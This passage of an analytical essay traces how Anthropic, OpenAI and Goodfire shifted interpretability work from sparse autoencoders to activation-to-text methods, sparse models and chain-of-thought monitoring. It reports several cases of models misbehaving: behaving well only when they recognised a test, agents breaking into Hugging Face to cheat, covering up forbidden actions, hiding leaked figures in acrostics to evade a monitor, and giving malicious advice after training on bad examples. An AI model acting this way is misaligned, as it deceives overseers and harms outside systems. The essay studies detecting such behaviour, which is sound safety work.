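Anthropic continued this work long after DeepMind had cut back. Its *Transformer Circuits Thread* website lists an October 2025 note on how to set a dictionary's starting values and a study of the geometry behind a counting task. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers reported that a feature's connections to later parts of the model help predict whether it will work for steering. If the result holds up, it addresses one weakness that *AxBench* had exposed, which is that a feature's description was a poor guide to its effect.

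### Checking Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release

Shortly before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic found that the model behaved better than its predecessors in scenarios designed to tempt it into misconduct, but sometimes remarked that the scenario looked like a test. If it behaved well only because it recognised the test, its good scores would be weak evidence of how it would behave with real users. Ordinary tests could not settle whether this was the case.

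Anthropic described its investigation in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. The interpretability team compared versions of the model from early and late in training and looked for SAE latents that had become more active in the test scenarios. Several of these latents responded to fake or suspicious content. The team also found directions for test recognition by comparing activations on prompts that looked like tests with activations on more natural prompts. It then reran the scenarios while steering the model away from these directions.

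After steering, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, so recognising the tests had probably improved its scores. Steering can disrupt a model in unintended ways, though, so some of the extra misbehaviour may have had other causes. Anthropic still judged the model better aligned than earlier ones and released it. This was the company's first system card to include interpretability tests, but it is hard to know how much they influenced the decision, because their results were consistent with the case for release.

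SAEs helped the team notice what had changed during training, but simple contrasts were enough for steering, which matches the pattern in the public tests. Nanda said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the study had also influenced him, so DeepMind was partly following Anthropic in using interpretability for safety work.

### The reasons Anthropic gave in December 2026

Lindsey described two main applied projects for the new horizon of 6 to 18 months. One is to detect misaligned reasoning that a model does not put into words, and the other is to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team has also continued basic research on how models think and how they generalise from their training.

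One reason for the change is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but this fails if the model can do the important reasoning without writing it out. Lindsey noted that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. He also cited OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI is a competitor and was reporting on its own product, so the evidence for this trend does not come only from Anthropic.

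Another reason was that AI systems, including Claude, had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) recounts how hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026 to find out how to cheat on a test. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists the company's 9 October report on unintended actions by Claude and an assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents. Investigators of such cases want to know what the model was "thinking" and what in its situation led it to act, but its output and written reasoning might not show this.

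The team also wanted to predict how training would affect a model's alignment. Developers train a model on a limited set of situations, and what it learns may carry over to other situations in unexpected ways. Developers who understood how this happens could change the training before the model misbehaved.

The remaining reason was that the old goal, a complete account of a model's mechanisms, had proved difficult to reach, while translating the model's activations into text was turning out to be practical. Anthropic already ran monitors based on such translations in its live systems, although Lindsey wrote that they were not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

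The update does not give the public SAE tests of early 2025 as a main reason. Anthropic's account is closest to the safety-urgency explanation, though it also shows some disappointment with full reverse-engineering. The team wants interpretability to support "legible public communication about the causes of misalignment". This would help the public understand an incident, and it would also have commercial value because it would help the company explain itself to customers, regulators and investors.

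### Asking a model to read activations

Two of the newer methods use a language model to describe activations in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, including researchers from Anthropic, introduced the earlier one, the activation oracle, in *Activation Oracles* (December 2025). They trained a language model to accept another model's activations as part of its prompt and answer questions about them. An investigator can insert an activation and ask, for example, whether the other model is hiding a secret word.

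The training questions had known answers, such as what instructions the model had received or which words came next in the text. The researchers then tested the oracle on problems it had not seen, including models that others had secretly trained to behave in particular ways. On all four auditing tasks, the best oracles matched or beat other methods that use a model's internals. But an oracle can give a fluent but wrong answer, and the investigator still has to think of the right question. The need for the right question matters because the main argument for SAEs was that they could discover the unexpected.

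A natural language autoencoder (NLA) does not need a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation *x* and writes a description *t*. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training aims to make the reconstruction error small:

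$$\text{error} = \lVert x - R(t) \rVert^2, \qquad t \sim V(x)$$

Here *V* is the verbaliser and *R* the reconstructor. An NLA represents the activation using only a passage of text, where an SAE uses a few active latents. Ordinary training relies on how tiny changes to a network affect the error, but the verbaliser's words are discrete choices that cannot change gradually. The researchers therefore used reinforcement learning, in which the verbaliser generates descriptions and becomes more likely to produce those that lead to accurate reconstructions.

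The team found that descriptions became more informative during training on all three models it tested, Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. For instance, the descriptions could mention a user's occupation or gender when the model had inferred it from context. In the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, NLAs revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this. The auditors checked these findings with other methods, such as changing the prompt.

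Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave NLAs to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents with baseline tools, and could succeed even without the model's training data. This makes the result stronger than that of the 2025 auditing exercise, in which searching the training data had also worked well. The evidence still comes from a company reporting on its own method, although the team released its code and trained NLAs for open models so that others could test them.

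The greatest danger is that an NLA may invent things, because nothing in its training directly rewards a description for being true or even readable. In the colour example, the activation was (2, 0.2). Suppose the verbaliser writes "strong red" and the reconstructor turns this into (2, 0), for an error of 0.04. If the verbaliser instead writes "strong red, and the user is lying", a reconstructor that has learned to ignore the second part will still produce (2, 0). The error is the same, so training does not penalise the false accusation. In principle, the two models could also develop a private code, in which an innocent phrase stands for something unrelated.

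To get round this problem, Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a language model to write example texts that strongly activate a given direction, rather than to describe the direction. Anyone can check an example by running the original model on it and measuring the activations. In tests on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method recovered activations better than an NLA did and identified the concepts behind steering vectors about as well. The examples also activated 89% of the SAE features that Feng set aside for testing. An investigator must still work out what the examples have in common, which an NLA is meant to do automatically.

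Saving compute is a poor explanation for Anthropic's move from SAEs to NLAs, because NLAs take much more compute to run. The verbaliser is a copy of the original model, so writing a 100-token description takes roughly as much compute as running the original for 100 tokens. Describing every token would therefore take about 100 times as much compute as running the model itself, whereas the million-latent SAE in the earlier calculation would add about 40%. A company could describe one token in every thousand and add only about 10%, but it could also run an SAE on only a sample of tokens.

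### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced a method that needs fewer resources in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They used it to look for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, even if it never does. They compare these concepts to the thoughts a person can report and reason with, as opposed to the much larger amount of unconscious processing. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

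Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an activation in the middle of the model would affect what comes out at the end. A Jacobian is a table of such effects, with one number for each pair of input and output entries. The effects differ from text to text, so the researchers average the tables over many positions. In outline, the lens gives each word in the model's vocabulary a score:

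$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\bar{J}\,h$$

Here *h* is the activation, $\bar{J}$ is the averaged table for that layer, and $W_U$ is the model's own final step, which turns activations into word scores. A high score for "test", for example, suggests that the model is disposed to write about tests, even if it is currently writing about something else.

A single unusual position can distort the average. Suppose increasing an activation raises the score for "test" by 2 at two positions but lowers it by 7 at a third, unusual one. The average is −1, so the lens would wrongly show the activation suppressing the word. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens, that sorts activations into clusters and learns how much weight to give each cluster. In practice it mostly discards the clusters that give poor results. In this example, it would drop the third position and recover the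 correct effect of 2. In the team's tests, the new lens found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

Because the lens is a single multiplication at each layer, a monitor that looks for one word can use a single direction, computed in advance by combining the tables. Apart from any rescaling in the model's final step, the monitor then takes the same compute to run as a linear probe, and it needs no labelled examples. SAEs were expected to offer the same convenience. But the lens can only express concepts as words in the model's vocabulary. Because it is designed to find what a model could say, it may miss automatic processing that the model can't put into words, so it cannot replace a full account of the model's mechanisms.

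| Method | What the investigator gets | How researchers build it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | A list of active latents | Train a dictionary to rebuild activations | Gaps and misleading descriptions |
| Activation oracle | An answer to a question | Train a language model on questions with known answers | Fluent wrong answers |
| NLA | A description in free text | Reward descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction | Invented details, high running cost |
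| Jacobian lens | Words the model is disposed to say | Average the effects of small changes | Noise, and concepts with no single word |

Some of the research connected with Anthropic has even returned to single neurons, which SAEs were supposed to replace. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) came out of the company's fellowship programme ten days before Lindsey's update. Earlier researchers had mostly studied what activates a neuron, but Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to study what it adds to the model's output. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds the word "John", responded both to a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to one about the author of a Gospel. The two questions look unrelated without knowing what the neuron adds.

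In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts still depended on many neurons, so making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them. If the result holds in larger models, the problem that made SAEs seem necessary may be smaller than researchers thought in 2023. The study also shows that work on the basic structure of models continued around Anthropic while the main team was changing its priorities.

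### How Anthropic still uses SAEs

Anthropic's auditors used SAEs and NLAs on the same model. For the Opus 4.6 system card, they compared pairs of contrasting prompts to pick out groups of relevant SAE features. Anthropic described the usual procedure in June 2026. Researchers find a conversation in which the model behaves worryingly and look for active features that may reflect a broader tendency, such as distress or awareness of being tested. They can then search other conversations for the same feature or trace the circuit behind it.

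Searching for a known feature is a form of detection, and linear probes had outperformed SAEs at detection. But an investigator who has just found a strange conversation may have only one example, which isn't enough to train a good probe. A ready-made SAE latent is useful then, even if a probe would eventually do better. Using SAEs this way therefore fits the evidence on discovery better than it first appears.

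The main practical complaint was that SAEs produce too much to read. If 50 latents are active for each token, a 400-token reply gives an investigator 20,000 entries, and many of them concern grammar or particular words. Der, Kamath and Thompson, working in the fellowship programme, tried averaging the activations over a whole conversation turn before training the SAE, which reduces the same reply to about 50 entries. They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

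In one conversation, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the model answered 95. The ordinary SAE's most active features were about digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's most active feature responded to incorrect answers in number puzzles, which is much closer to what an auditor needs to know.

The averaged version loses detail. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the correct turn among ten 74% of the time using the averaged features and 95% of the time using the ordinary ones, which often captured exact phrases. But when choosing which features better described the whole turn, it preferred the averaged ones 77% of the time.

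### What Anthropic stood to gain

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a race between interpretability and the growing power of AI, and wanted researchers to develop something like a brain scan for models. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Amodei also wrote that the company would try to use interpretability for commercial advantage, especially in industries where customers need explanations for decisions, and he advised competitors who disliked this to invest in it too.

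The essay is good evidence that Anthropic had a commercial motive for interpretability, a motive Delaney and colleagues had thought weak for AI companies in general. But that motive does not predict the changes of 2026 very well. A bank that must explain why it refused a loan needs a trustworthy account of how the model reached its decision, and an NLA's description could be made up. If Anthropic had been pursuing the market Amodei described, it would have had more reason to continue with circuits.

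The 2027 target fits the changes better because it called for reliable detection, which does not require a complete account of the model. The team moved closer to the target by concentrating on monitors and investigations, but a few weeks before 2027 it still did not trust its monitors as a main defence. A missed target could have encouraged the team to choose work with quicker results, whether it worried more about safety or about the company's promises.

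Anthropic's commercial position changed greatly in the meantime. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put the company ahead of its rivals, largely because of its early focus on business customers. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, and it filed the public version on 26 October. In that filing, Anthropic reported revenue of $16.286 billion for the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026).

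Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of, though, and this list ran to 93 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the filing played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary problem. He saw the core of the business plan as using AI to speed up AI development, which the company said it needed to do to keep up with its rivals.

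None of the ten main points that Mowshowitz took from the filing concerns interpretability. If Anthropic had reorganised the team to impress investors, we might expect its pitch to them to give interpretability more prominence. Mowshowitz also reported that the company had $131 billion in hand, so a shortage of money is unlikely to have forced the team to give up long-term research. Researchers could still have had to compete for computing power and staff.

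A stock market listing could affect safety research in other ways. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* suggests that if OpenAI released a more powerful model first, analysts might see Anthropic as slow and too safe. That would favour methods that let researchers finish an audit before a launch over a programme that might take many years. At most, though, the prospect of a listing reinforced a change that was already under way.

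The need to audit each model before release is a more convincing source of product pressure. Anthropic has to assess every new model on a schedule set partly by competition, and an investigator can read an NLA's description much faster than a set of circuit graphs. But outside safety experts were asking for better evidence too. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks from misalignment. It agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Better audits would help Anthropic both to release models and to recognise a model that it should not release, so we cannot infer from its decision to prioritise audits which of these it cared about more.

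### Why the announcement came a year after DeepMind's

Both *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* and Lindsey's update looked back over the previous year, so the gap is about a year whether we compare the announcements or the changes. Anthropic might have been slower to accept the evidence, reluctant to abandon a large investment, or pursuing a different goal. It might also have changed only when incidents forced it to.

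Anthropic's researchers knew about the problems with SAEs early. Lindsey and Joshua Batson co-wrote the January 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues, along with Conmy and Nanda of DeepMind. Subhash Kantamneni, who had led the study of SAE probes on 113 tasks, was one of three lead authors on Anthropic's NLA paper. The team may have given the negative results less weight than DeepMind did. It was still developing SAEs in June 2026, which would be odd if it had simply taken longer to reach DeepMind's conclusion.

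Sunk investment is harder to rule out as a motive. Anthropic had trained some of the largest dictionaries, built its circuit tools on related methods and owed much of its interpretability reputation to this work. A team in that position might look for reasons to continue, but it might also continue because circuit tracing had produced discoveries that no probe could match. Either motive would have led to the same publications in 2025. The best evidence against a strong attachment to SAEs is that Anthropic's researchers developed NLAs and the Jacobian lens, and that its fellows questioned whether single neurons were as hard to read as believed.

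The incidents of 2026 help explain why Lindsey emphasised investigations so much, but they came too late to have started the change. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, after auditing it with NLAs, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened in July. Mythos 5.2, his example of a model that can reason silently, came out less than a month before the update. But concern about hidden reasoning was older. The problem with Sonnet 4.5 had already shown in September 2025 that a model's behaviour in tests could be misleading.

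Different goals explain most of the delay. DeepMind had tested SAEs on detecting a problem that researchers could name, and linear probes already did that better. Anthropic wanted to find out what a model was thinking without knowing what to look for, which a probe cannot do. Activation oracles, NLAs and the Jacobian lens were good alternatives for this purpose, but they appeared only between December 2025 and July 2026. Lindsey's remark that translating activations into text had become practical supports this reading. Once Anthropic had other ways to look for the unexpected, it could lower the priority of full decomposition and keep SAEs as one method among several.

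## OpenAI: sparse models, written reasoning and continued use of autoencoders

OpenAI published no statement like Google DeepMind's or Anthropic's, so we have to judge from its work whether it changed course. In November 2025, it took on a more ambitious goal, training models that people could understand connection by connection, but it kept using SAEs until at least that December. The clearest change was in its approach to monitoring. In 2024, OpenAI planned to test SAE features for monitoring its most advanced models, but the live monitoring it described in September 2026 is based on what a model writes and does.

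### Why bad advice made GPT-4o malicious

Three months after the main negative results, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., June 2025) used an SAE to investigate emergent misalignment. Other researchers had found this effect in GPT-4o, which gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after further training on insecure code. OpenAI's team produced the same effect by training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

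The team trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. It ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after the harmful training, and picked the 1,000 latents whose average activation had risen most. It then steered with each latent, and counted it as a likely cause if adding its direction made the normal model malicious and subtracting it made the retrained model behave better. The team kept the ten strongest and read the texts that activated them.

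The strongest latent responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona". Several other latents responded to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. This suggests that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that rewarding it for bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, along with their other habits.

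Here the researchers knew about the behaviour but not the concept behind it. Someone building a probe would naturally have collected examples of insecure code or bad advice, and might never have thought to look for a type of character.

The latent also gave an early warning of misalignment, becoming more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The test found a problem only when bad examples made up 25% of the data for health advice and 75% for code. But the team had chosen this latent using models it already knew were misaligned. When it ranked latents using only the new training data, the toxic persona and three sarcasm latents were among the top 100. An investigator who did not know what was wrong might therefore have found them by reading about 100 descriptions, but would still have needed a way to tell which ones mattered.

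Wang and colleagues called the work "a positive update" on the usefulness of SAEs and said they had made faster progress with them than with simpler methods. That is almost the opposite of DeepMind's conclusion in March, but the two teams had used SAEs for different tasks. The OpenAI team acknowledged that its case was also fairly easy. The bad behaviour was easy to produce and recognise, and the extra training was brief, so the changes it caused stood out.

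OpenAI also had a commercial reason to care about this problem. The company lets customers train its models further on their own data, and Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could use such a service to make a model misaligned. Here, product needs would have favoured keeping SAEs.

### Tracing a single bad answer

The persona study needed two versions of a model, one normal and one misaligned. It could also miss the real causes, because the latents that change most are not always the ones that matter most. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, tried to solve both problems by studying one model that answered the same prompt sometimes well and sometimes badly. For each latent *i*, they estimated how much it had contributed to an answer:

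$$\delta_i = -(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((a - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

Here *a* is the activation, $\bar{a}$ is its average over many prompts, and $d_i$ is the latent's direction. The loss is low when the model assigns the answer a high probability, and *g* measures how the loss changes with the activation.

Suppose the activation measures 3 along a latent's direction on this prompt and 1 on average, and each extra unit lowers the loss on the bad answer by 0.2. The latent's score for the bad answer is 0.2 × (3 − 1) = 0.4. If each extra unit also raises the loss on the good answer by 0.1, its score for that answer is −0.2. The difference of 0.6 marks the latent as a possible cause of the bad answer. A latent that is much more active but affects neither answer scores zero. The estimate is rough, but it avoids running the model separately for each of 2 million latents.

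The researchers tried this on a model trained to give inaccurate health information and on another that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. In both cases, the 100 highest-scoring latents included more that could change the behaviour than the earlier method had found. The same latent, which responded to provocative political argument, ranked first in both cases. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%.

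OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, also from December 2025, examines the latents that became less active after the harmful training. One normally activates as the assistant starts its reply. When the researchers increased its activity, every misaligned model's misalignment score fell below 1%, and the answers stayed coherent.

These studies are consistent with the finding that SAEs are poor steering tools, because the researchers used steering to check whether a latent caused a behaviour. A latent can cause a behaviour without being the best way to control it. Dupre la Tour and Mossing published their method on 1 December 2025, the same day DeepMind's team announced its pragmatic approach. OpenAI and DeepMind had access to the same test results but were still investing in SAEs to different degrees.

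### Training a model that people can read

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) raised a different problem with SAEs from the one found in practical tests. A circuit built from latents can look simple because each latent hides a complicated computation that nobody has explained. The circuit's simplicity may therefore partly reflect the researchers' choice of units. They instead trained a new model whose workings are simple from the start.

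A weight is the strength of one connection inside a network. In an ordinary, or dense, model, almost no weights are zero, so each neuron is connected to thousands of others. The OpenAI team trained small models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. After every training update, the team kept the weights furthest from zero in each table of weights and set the rest to zero. With a limit of two, a table holding 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.6 would become 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.6. A weight that had been set to zero could return if a later update made it large enough. The team began with all the weights and gradually tightened the limit, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

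A neuron with so few connections cannot easily spread a concept over many parts of the model. This should reduce superposition during training, whereas an SAE is meant to undo it afterwards.

The team then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. An automated search removed as many parts of the model as it could, fixing each removed part at its average activity. The remaining circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that was equally good at predicting code. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, which showed that the model depended on it.

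Researchers then spent about a day on each of three circuits, which they had chosen because they looked simple.

| Task | How the circuit works | Connections of the parts involved |
|---|---|---|
| Close text with the right quotation mark | Detects the opening mark and copies its type to the end | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 |
| Close a simple or nested list | Averages a signal for open brackets, then applies a threshold | 283, plus 1,217 in parts left out of the description |
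| Recall whether a variable is a set or text | Copies the variable's name to its definition, then copies the type back | 100 |

The team was optimistic that someone could discover the first circuit without having the task in mind, but thought the other two would be hard to discover that way.

The list circuit allowed a good test of whether the researchers had understood the model. The circuit averages over all the preceding text, so extra text should weaken its signal. For example, two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens, but only 0.02 among 100. The researchers correctly predicted that the model would fail to detect that it was inside a nested list if the list was long enough. Predicting this unfamiliar failure is much more convincing evidence for their explanation than a tidy diagram would be. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

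Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability, and the team thinks they are unlikely ever to match the most advanced models. The team also struggled to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

A possible workaround is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at each layer. Each bridge is a kind of SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations, so OpenAI was still using a form of the technique. In one test, the researchers changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened the text. After the bridge translated this change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A second test had a weaker effect. The team suggested building a bridged model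 for one narrow subject, such as deception.

Later work gave the approach some support. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, unlike weights in dense models.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls the project "a very ambitious bet". An SAE can find a useful latent in a commercial model today, even if nobody understands the rest of the model. The sparse method offers a much fuller explanation, but only of models that are too weak to sell. The bet will succeed only if large dense models contain similar circuits, or if the bridges between sparse and dense models work at a much larger scale.

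### Gao's answer to the pragmatic case

Leo Gao was first author on both the weight-sparse paper and OpenAI's 2024 paper on SAEs. Within a week of DeepMind's December statement, he defended the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking for himself and not OpenAI's team.

Gao compares pragmatic methods to finding a fault in a program by making it print messages. Each message reveals a little, and together they can be misleading. A debugger shows what the program is doing at each step, so it quickly exposes wrong assumptions. He thinks understanding a model's mechanisms would help in the same way when several explanations fit its behaviour, for example when it might be pretending to be well behaved.

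Gao also expects future AI to be very different from today's models. If nobody knows why a safety method works, nobody can tell when it will stop working. He thinks many pragmatic methods will certainly fail at some point, and that their supporters are hoping they last long enough.

DeepMind's team had complained that it was hard to tell whether ambitious research was making progress. Gao disagrees, and compares his team's sparse models with earlier work. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500. In the sparse models, behaviours of roughly similar complexity can be explained with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao concedes that the comparison is not quite fair, because his team built its models to be readable.

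Gao also wants stricter tests. One would replace a model's activations with the values that an explanation predicts and check whether the model still works. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests he can think of, which leaves plenty of room to measure improvement. This partly answers DeepMind, whose researchers had relied on reconstruction error, a much weaker test. But a perfect score would not show that the explanation helps to make a model safer, which DeepMind's proxy tasks are meant to measure.

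One reader of Gao's essay doubted that the goal is achievable. A model contains more detail than any person can hold in mind, and being certain of even one answer about it would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. Models can also compensate when a researcher removes a part, which makes it harder to tell what the part did. If the aim is only to get more reliable answers than pragmatic methods provide, the reader saw no reason to call it ambitious. The reader still wanted most of the ambitious projects to continue.

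So part of the disagreement is about facts. Nobody knows whether capable models work in ways that people can understand, or whether circuits in small sparse models resemble those in large dense ones. Gao admits that full understanding "might not even be possible". Research can at least reduce this uncertainty. Gao thinks a readable version of GPT-1 is within reach, and it would be useful evidence.

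The rest of the disagreement is about priorities. DeepMind's team wants useful results in case AGI arrives soon, while Gao accepts a high risk of failure for the chance of a large reward. Someone could agree with everything Gao believes about neural networks and still choose linear probes because time is short, and someone as pessimistic as the DeepMind team could still want a few people to try Gao's approach. Another reader was glad that the two companies were taking different approaches, since both would learn from the results.

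### Monitoring what models write

Alongside its ambitious work on sparse models, OpenAI was investing in chain-of-thought monitoring, a pragmatic method with much quicker results. In this method, a second model checks a reasoning model's written thinking for signs of deception or cheating. When OpenAI announced its sparse models, it described this monitoring as immediately useful but called full reliance on it "a brittle strategy".

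The method suits a company that sells reasoning models. The model already writes out its reasoning because doing so improves its answers, and the monitor does not need to interpret any activations. Monitoring still costs money because another model has to read everything. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use involving tools, at what it called "significant compute cost". Saving money cannot explain that decision, but OpenAI may have wanted to avoid another embarrassing incident.

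OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how well this monitoring works. In some tests, researchers add something, such as a hint, to a task and ask a monitor whether it changed the model's answer. In others, the monitor must work out which steps the model took or whether it was trying to cheat. In its simplest form, the score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears, so a monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72.

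Astra's chain of thought scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. Lindsey at Anthropic cited this decline. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of equal length, much of the gap disappeared, but not all of it. In one set of health questions, a change to the task shifted Astra's answers, but its written reasoning gave a justification that seemed unrelated to the change. Making the model write more would not solve that problem.

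When the monitor saw only actions and final answers, it did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra's misbehavior was easier to spot. In one test, both models leaked confidential figures, but Sol concealed them in acrostics and image captions, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous comments. Gizmodo highlighted another finding from the system card, that just telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its chain of thought disproportionately.

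Shorter reasoning usually makes a model faster and cheaper to run. A company can therefore have a commercial interest in shortening it, even though this makes the model harder to monitor. That interest may or may not have influenced Astra's design.

OpenAI said it would not let monitoring worsen past a certain limit unless it had new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It named activation monitoring as one possible alternative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also concludes that auditors need methods beyond the chain of thought. This gives the company a safety reason to study models' internals more. Its leaders were already seeking outside help. They held talks with Goodfire that summer while staff tried to explain a series of security breaches, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How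 AI ‘Thinks’*.

### The end of the Superalignment team

The best-known sign of commercial pressure on OpenAI's safety research, the breakup of its Superalignment team, came before any of this. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023, under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much more intelligent than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike, who soon joined Anthropic, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power.

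Sutskever and Leike were both authors of the paper on GPT-4's SAE, which OpenAI published the month after they left. The break-up therefore affected people behind the company's largest SAE project, and it came more than six months before the main test results of 2025. If OpenAI had abandoned SAEs then, the shared-evidence explanation would have failed its hoop test, and product pressure would have been a strong candidate.

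But Gao and Tom Dupré la Tour, the paper's first two authors, stayed and continued this kind of research. Leike's account is good evidence that long-term safety work had to compete with products for resources, even though he was leaving after a disagreement. It is much weaker evidence about interpretability, because that research continued after the team ended.

### Did the most commercial lab give up first?

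If product pressure makes companies abandon ambitious interpretability, the company under the most pressure should do so first. OpenAI is a good candidate because it depends on selling its models and, unlike Google DeepMind, has no rich parent company. On 6 November 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI expected to end the year with annualised revenue above $20 billion and had committed about $1.4 trillion to data centres over eight years. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, promotes the model for "the most demanding professional work".

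The prediction fails in this simple form. OpenAI announced its decision to pursue sparse models a week after Altman's statement and 18 days before DeepMind gave up full reverse-engineering. The sparse models had no obvious commercial use, and their inventors said the models would probably never compete with ordinary ones.

However, continuing this research may have required few resources. The weight-sparse paper has six authors and uses very small models, so even a thousandfold loss of efficiency would cost far less than it would in a commercial model. A company could fund such a project, gain some prestige and attract researchers while spending most of its safety budget on monitoring its products. Papers do not show how OpenAI divided its staff and computing power. They also appear long after a project begins, so the work published in late 2025 reflects earlier decisions and does not show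 how much support the research had in 2026.

Product pressure explains more about which methods OpenAI put into use. The company built its monitoring around text that its products already generate, and used the sparse models only in research. Urgent concern about safety could have led to the same choice, because written reasoning was ready to use and the sparse method was not. The large cost of monitoring Astra suggests that OpenAI was not simply trying to save money, but the company could have accepted that cost out of concern for either safety or its reputation.

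OpenAI is also hard to reconcile with the shared-evidence explanation. The negative results were public, yet three months later its researchers had become more positive about SAEs. The explanation still holds if the results gave labs a reason to stop using SAEs to detect known concepts but not to stop using them to find unknown ones. OpenAI's studies of misalignment mostly fit that division, although Wang and colleagues also recommended SAE-based classifiers for detecting bad behaviour. OpenAI's continued use of SAEs rules out the stronger claim that the results of early 2025 were so damaging that any well-informed lab would have dropped the technique.

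## Goodfire and other companies that sell interpretability

Interpretability is the whole business of Goodfire, a San Francisco start-up that began in 2024, but only a small part of the business at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Commercial pressure should therefore be easiest to see at Goodfire, though it could push the company in either direction. Goodfire had a reason to defend SAEs longer than anyone else, because it built its first product on them, and a reason to drop them sooner, because its customers could leave if something else worked better. Which reason is stronger depends on the product, since a company that sells access to an SAE needs people to believe in SAEs, while one that sells better models can use any method that works.

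### From Ember to a platform for designing models

Tom McGrath, who had led a research team at Google DeepMind, founded Goodfire with Eric Ho, now its chief executive, and Dan Balsam. According to Contrary Research, which profiles start-ups, the company launched its main product, Ember, in December 2024. Ember was an online service that let developers change a model's behaviour by turning its features up or down. The features came from SAEs, so customers were paying for something like the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, except that they could choose which features to adjust.

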